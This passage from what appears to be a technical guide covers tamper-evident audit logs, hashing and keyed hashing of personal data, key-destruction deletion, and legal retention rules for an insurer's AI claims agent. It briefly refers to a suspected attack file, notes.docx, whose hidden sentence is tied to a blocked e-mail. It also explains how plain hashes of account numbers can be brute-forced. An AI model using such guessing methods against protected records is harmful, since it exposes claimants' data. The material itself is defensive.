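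Even with good records, some claims are much harder to support than to refute. Suppose the insurer states that a person approved every outgoing e-mail in October. Zhao shows that one sent message with no match in a complete log of approvals refutes this. To support the claim, the insurer must match every message to an approval and show that no message could have left by an unrecorded route.

### When a simple chain is enough

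The choice depends mostly on who might dispute the record. A chain without checkpoints is enough for a team that trusts its administrators and mainly wants to detect damaged files or careless edits. If a regulator, customer or court might doubt the insurer itself, the chain needs outside checkpoints.

For the insurer, a signed chain with checkpoints sent regularly to its auditor is probably enough. The insurer's log grows by a million entries in about three months, and a program can recheck that many within minutes. A Merkle tree becomes worthwhile if outsiders often need proof of single entries, or if the log is too large to recheck in full.

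These checks detect changes only if someone runs them. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows that no one will audit an entry. Someone other than the log's administrator should therefore run the check every night and compare the result with the auditor's latest checkpoint. That person can also occasionally alter an entry in a copy of the log to confirm that the check detects the change.

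## How long to keep records and how to limit what they expose

The insurer's audit trail contains copies of the data the insurer wants to protect, so a thief who can't break into the claims system could steal the trail instead. Before the agent makes its first call, the bank details of 1,200 people are already in the stored e-mail, its attached archive and the extracted claims.csv. The names then appear again in tool results, the model's context, drafts and the manager's approval screen.

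### Full content, a redacted copy or a hash

For each item, the insurer can keep the full content, a copy without the sensitive values, or only a hash. The right choice depends on what an investigator could no longer do without the full content.

| Item | Reasonable choice | What a redacted copy makes impossible | What a hash alone makes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original archive | Full | Showing exactly which bytes arrived | Scanning it again with a newer tool |
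| Manifest | Full | Finding an item by the sender's name for it | Listing what the archive held |
| Extracted text | Hash, while the archive and the same extractor exist | Seeing every word the tool returned | Reading it after the archive is gone |
| Prompts | Full request, with standard instructions stored once | Checking details of what the employee authorised | Knowing what the employee asked for |
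| Tool results | Full if the source can change, otherwise a hash | Tracing a removed value to a later call | Recovering a web page or search result |
| Responses | Full | Telling exactly what a recipient learned | Knowing whom to warn |
| Approvals | Full, with the screen | Judging whether the manager saw the problem | Learning who decided, and why |

Redaction can destroy the most important evidence. The outside address in notes.docx links the hidden sentence to the blocked e-mail, and a program that deletes all addresses would remove that link. If the program instead replaces this address with "address 1" everywhere in the case, an investigator can still trace the connection. Because the redacted copy's bytes differ from the original's, the copy also needs its own hash and a reference to the original file.

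These choices can change as records age. The insurer might keep full content for the first few months, when most questions arise, and only the decisions after that.

File names need the same protection as file contents. Even if nobody can open the files, a manifest entry such as "Keller_Maria_hip_operation.pdf" discloses a patient's operation, and "dismissal_J_Braun.docx" discloses a planned dismissal. Ordinary ZIP encryption leaves these names readable. Names also get into e-mail subjects and error messages, so a log with no documents in it can still expose patients. Logs that many people can read should use item numbers, with the real names stored beside the content.

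### Why a plain hash does not hide a customer number

A plain SHA-256 hash does little to protect customer or account numbers in the log. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and one modern graphics card can hash them all within a few seconds.

A salt, a random value added before hashing, helps less than people often assume, because programs usually store it beside the hash, where an attacker can read both. The salt stops the attacker from using one precomputed list for every customer, but he can still repeat the search for each one. At a billion guesses a second, searching for 1,200 customers takes 20 minutes.

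A deliberately slow hash function makes each guess take longer. At a tenth of a second per guess, a billion guesses take about three years on one processor, but only 28 hours on a thousand rented ones.

Longer texts can be guessable too. Suppose an attacker knows the insurer's standard letter and has a list of 1,200 claimants and 50 common diagnoses. The letter then has only 60,000 possible versions, and the attacker can hash each one to find which matches the recorded hash. A photograph has far too many possible versions to guess, but anyone who already has a copy can use the hash to confirm that the insurer received it.

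### Keyed hashes and where the key lives

The keyed hash that the gateway uses to match account numbers in outgoing messages can also protect customer numbers in the log. The usual method is called HMAC:

tag = HMAC(key, customer number)

If a hash is keyed, an attacker who lacks the key can't test guesses against it. Version 4 of PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, accepts hashing as protection for stored card numbers only if the hash is keyed.

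The same number and key always give the same tag, so the insurer can search for a person without storing readable numbers in the index. If Maria Keller asks which records concern her, software computes her tag and looks it up. But anyone who can see the tags can tell when the same person appears in several cases. Using a different key for each case prevents this, but then the insurer can't find all of a person's records with a single tag.

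The key should be stored in a hardware security module, a device that computes tags but doesn't release the key, or in a cloud service that works the same way. If the key were on the log server or in the agent's settings, anyone who copied the log could also copy the key.

An administrator who is allowed to send numbers to the device can still use it to guess. A billion guesses take less than 12 days at 1,000 requests a second but more than three years at ten a second, so the device needs a limit on the request rate and an alarm for unusual volumes.

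### Deleting content without breaking the chain

The insurer cannot justify keeping personal data indefinitely, but removing a customer's name from an old entry makes the hash chain fail its check.

This problem is harder to solve for blockchains, because many parties hold copies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, adopted final guidance on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) favour keeping only the minimum of personal data in the chain and the rest outside it. For personal data that must be in the chain, they recommend encryption, salted or keyed hashes, or cryptographic commitments. The advice also suits the insurer's log, although it is not a blockchain.

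A commitment is a hash that also covers a long random value:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the content and r is 32 random bytes, which the gateway stores with the content and nowhere else. Anyone who receives r and m can check that they match c. Without r, guessing m is impractical, even if m is a single customer number. An ordinary salt is stored beside the hash, but the insurer keeps r secret. Unlike a keyed hash, a commitment lets the insurer prove one record to an outsider without handing over a key that protects all the others.

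The example chain had the file hash d319 in its second entry. In a chain designed for deletion, that entry has two parts.

| Part of e-202 | Where it is | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Event number, time, tool, decision | Chain | Still readable |
| Commitment, 71ce | Chain | Still readable, but nobody can match it to anything |
| User, file name, hash d319, text of notes.docx, random value r | Separate store, encrypted with the key for this case | Unreadable |

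To delete the case, the insurer destroys the case's key. Every copy of the encrypted content becomes unreadable at once, including copies on old backup tapes that would be tedious to search. The chain still passes every check because its entries haven't changed, and the auditor's checkpoints still match.

The method works only if there is no other copy of the key and no decrypted copy of the content, for example in a search index or an investigator's download folder. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports the EDPB's warning that destroying a key protects the data only until somebody breaks the encryption. The insurer should therefore delete the encrypted files too, and rely on destroying the key only for backups it can't easily edit.

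Deleting records by destroying their key also gives a dishonest administrator a quick way to destroy evidence while the chain stays intact. Two people should have to confirm any key destruction outside the normal schedule, and the key service should wait two weeks before carrying it out. The gateway adds an entry to the chain with the case number, the date, the rule and the people who confirmed. An investigator can then at least tell a routine deletion from one ordered the day after a complaint.

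If a case has a single key, destroying it erases the data of all 1,200 people in claims.csv, even when only one of them has a right to erasure. The insurer can instead write a new copy of the table without that person's row, encrypt it with a new key, record a new commitment and destroy the old key. It has to do the same for the archive and the e-mail, which also contain the row. It can then no longer prove what the supplier sent, so it should first check whether it needs the original for a legal claim, which is one of the exceptions to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

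### Whether the remainder is still personal data

Under the GDPR, information is personal if it relates to someone who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. A commitment whose random value is gone is probably not personal, but the rest of the entry may still be. If the claims system still lists case 17 as Maria Keller's, then "case 17, message sent, 14:05" is information about her, even if the content has been deleted. A random case number solves this only if the insurer also deletes the list that connects it to her claim. Staff identifiers raise the same problem, since "approved by employee 0233" remains information about the claims manager.

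In *EDPS v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data can be personal data for one holder but not for another, depending on whether each can identify the person. On that reasoning, the auditor's checkpoints are very unlikely to be personal data for the auditor.

The law firm Slaughter and May criticises the EDPB's final guidelines for not explaining when, after this judgment, encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) reports that draft guidelines on anonymisation are out for consultation, so more guidance may follow.

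Until this is settled, it is safer to treat the chain as personal data and give it an end date. The gateway can start a new chain each year, using the last hash of the old one as its starting value. When every record that depends on the old chain has expired, the insurer deletes the whole chain, and the newer chains still pass their checks.

### What the law requires

Few laws give a number of months for an agent's records, and those that do cover particular systems or kinds of data.

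| Rule | Whom it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | At least six months |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(e) | Anyone who handles personal data within its scope | No longer than the purpose requires |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health plans, most healthcare providers and their contractors | Six years for required documentation, none stated for raw logs |
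| PCI DSS, version 4 | Organisations that handle payment-card data | 12 months, the latest three available immediately |

The AI Act's rule on what to log is broad and does not require an organisation to store every prompt in full. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale and during use. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification.

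*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The argument is sensible for investigations, and this insurer's approval records partly address it. But it goes well beyond Article 12's wording as a reading of the law, and following it would mean recording more about employees.

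According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial law keep the logs as part of the documentation that law already requires. This rule may well apply to insurers.

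These duties start on the postponed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under the regulation, a system already in use before the start date that applies to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards (Council of the EU, 2026). The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

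Even then, the rule would probably not cover the insurer's agent, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* page supports this reading. The data-protection blog datenschutz notizen calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. For this agent, six months is only a convenient number, and the insurer has to justify its retention periods under the GDPR.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period because how long a record can be kept depends on its purpose. That purpose must be more specific than "we might need it one day." For example, a company might keep a message because a customer can still sue over it, which also suggests when the retention period should end.

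The security rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires systems to record activity. It also sets a six-year retention period for policies, procedures and written records of actions the rule requires. HIPAA is often cited as requiring six years of logs, but whether a raw access log counts as one of these written records is debatable. Many organisations keep logs for six years to be safe.

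PCI DSS is a contractual standard, not a law, and covers payment card data. It doesn't apply to the account numbers in claims.csv, but it would apply if customers' card details entered the pipeline. It prohibits most organisations from storing a card's security code after the payment is authorised, even in encrypted form. If the audit trail copied a customer's e-mail containing the code, the insurer would break that rule however soon it deleted the copy.

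### The logging standard is not finished in Europe

ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to set common requirements for logging events in AI systems. Smith (2026) wrote in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. The German standards body DIN now lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the European version as a final draft.

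A second standard, prEN 18229-1, is being developed in Europe alongside the AI Act. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page lists 28 May 2026 as the date it went out for comment and 30 May 2027 as its publication date. An insurer can use the drafts to check its list of fields, but a vendor that advertises compliance with "the AI Act logging standard" is citing a standard that isn't final yet.

### Legal holds

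Scheduled deletion of records has to stop when a court requires it. A legal hold is an instruction to preserve records that may matter in a dispute, even if their normal retention period has ended.

The best-known case on retaining AI logs arose from the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, reports that on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order included conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws gave people a right to erase. A few days later she refused to reconsider, because it was too early to weigh the burden against the benefit.

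On 9 October the court approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and had to keep preserving data from selected accounts. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, quotes a news report that the saved logs would remain accessible in the case. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), updated on 22 October, the data from April to September 2025 is stored in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team can open.

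For more than four months, OpenAI had to keep conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI called the demand an overreach, while the court worried that deleted evidence could not be recovered. Both positions are reasonable, so a company in this situation needs a system that can keep some records without keeping all of them. Maatman and colleagues recommend controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product. They are lawyers drawing lessons from one case, but their advice takes little work to follow if the insurer plans for it early.

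If each case has its own key, the insurer can place a hold by marking the relevant keys, which prevents the key service from destroying them. The hold record should list the dispute, the person who ordered the hold, its scope and a review date. Without a review date, holds tend to outlast their disputes, because no one gets into trouble for keeping data a little longer.

### Who may read the trail

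Most people who work with the agent don't need to see the content it handles. A developer needs times, tool names and error codes. The claims manager needs the message in front of her. Only an investigator with a particular case needs the stored files, and the agent needs no access to old cases.

The content is encrypted and nobody can open it without a key from the key service, so the service is a good place to record access. Each entry should record who opened which items, when, for which case and why. For cases with health data or bulk records, a second person should approve the request. If an investigator searches by name, the access log should store a keyed hash of the search term, or the log will gradually become a list of people under investigation.

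Somebody other than the investigators has to read the access log. Counting the cases each employee opens is a good start. An employee who normally opens three a week and opens 400 in one afternoon should have to explain why. The audit trail also shows how fast each reviewer works and how often she is wrong. The insurer should decide in advance whether managers may use this information to judge staff, and tell the staff what it decides.

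### Copies at model and tool providers

Destroying a key has no effect on copies outside the insurer. A provider that hosts the model receives everything in the context window, and other companies may run the mail server, the malware scanner and the monitoring dashboard.

Under OpenAI's published terms, how long it keeps data depends on the customer's contract. OpenAI normally removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. The 2025 court order suspended that deletion for ordinary customers. It didn't affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI doesn't store their inputs and outputs and so had nothing to preserve.

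Zero retention makes the audit trail harder to verify, because investigators can no longer compare it with the provider's stored copies. For an insurer that handles medical reports, reducing exposure seems more important than keeping that check, provided that the insurer's own trail has outside checkpoints. A company that expects others to doubt its records might reasonably choose 30-day retention.

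The insurer needs a list of every outside service that receives file content. The list should record what each service receives, how long the service keeps it and how the insurer can have it deleted. Some public malware scanning services share submitted files with other customers. Looking up a file's hash on these services discloses much less than uploading the file, so it is the better first step. Under the GDPR, the insurer's contract with a company that processes personal data for it must require that company to delete or return the data when the service ends.

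### A retention schedule for the insurer

The insurer needs two encryption keys for each case because it should keep records of decisions longer than files. The content key protects what came in and what the agent read, and the decision key protects outgoing messages and approvals.

Six months is a reasonable time to keep the content key. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed before anyone acted on the records of the Medicare incident, so a 30-day limit could have erased them first. The four-year period for decisions is based on how long people have to sue. In Germany, for example, the normal period is three years from the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the claim, so someone who learns of a leak in January has almost four years.

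In the table, "judgement" means that no law sets the number, although the GDPR still requires the insurer to justify it.

| Record | Form | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored e-mail, archive, manifest and extracted items | Full, under the content key | Six months | Judgement |
| Prompts and tool results | Full, or a hash if software can regenerate them, under the content key | Six months | Judgement |
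| Sent messages | Full text under the decision key, attachments under the content key | Four years for the text, six months for attachments | Judgement, based on the time limit for claims |
| Approvals and refusals | Full, with the screen, under the decision key | Four years | Judgement, based on the time limit for claims |
| notes.docx and other files from a suspected attack | Full, in isolated storage under a separate key | One year after the investigation ends | Judgement |
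| Index of keyed hashes | Tags and case numbers | As long as the record each tag points to | Judgement |
| Chain entries | No names or content | Until the last record that depends on them expires, normally five years | Judgement |
| Access log | People, cases and reasons | Five years | Judgement |
| Debugging logs | Times, tools and error codes | 14 days | Judgement |
| Copies at the model provider | None, or full | None, or 30 days | Contract |
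| Logs, if the agent becomes a high-risk system under Annex III | Automatic event logs | At least six months, from 2 December 2027 | Law |
| Anything under a legal hold | Unchanged | Until the hold ends | Law |
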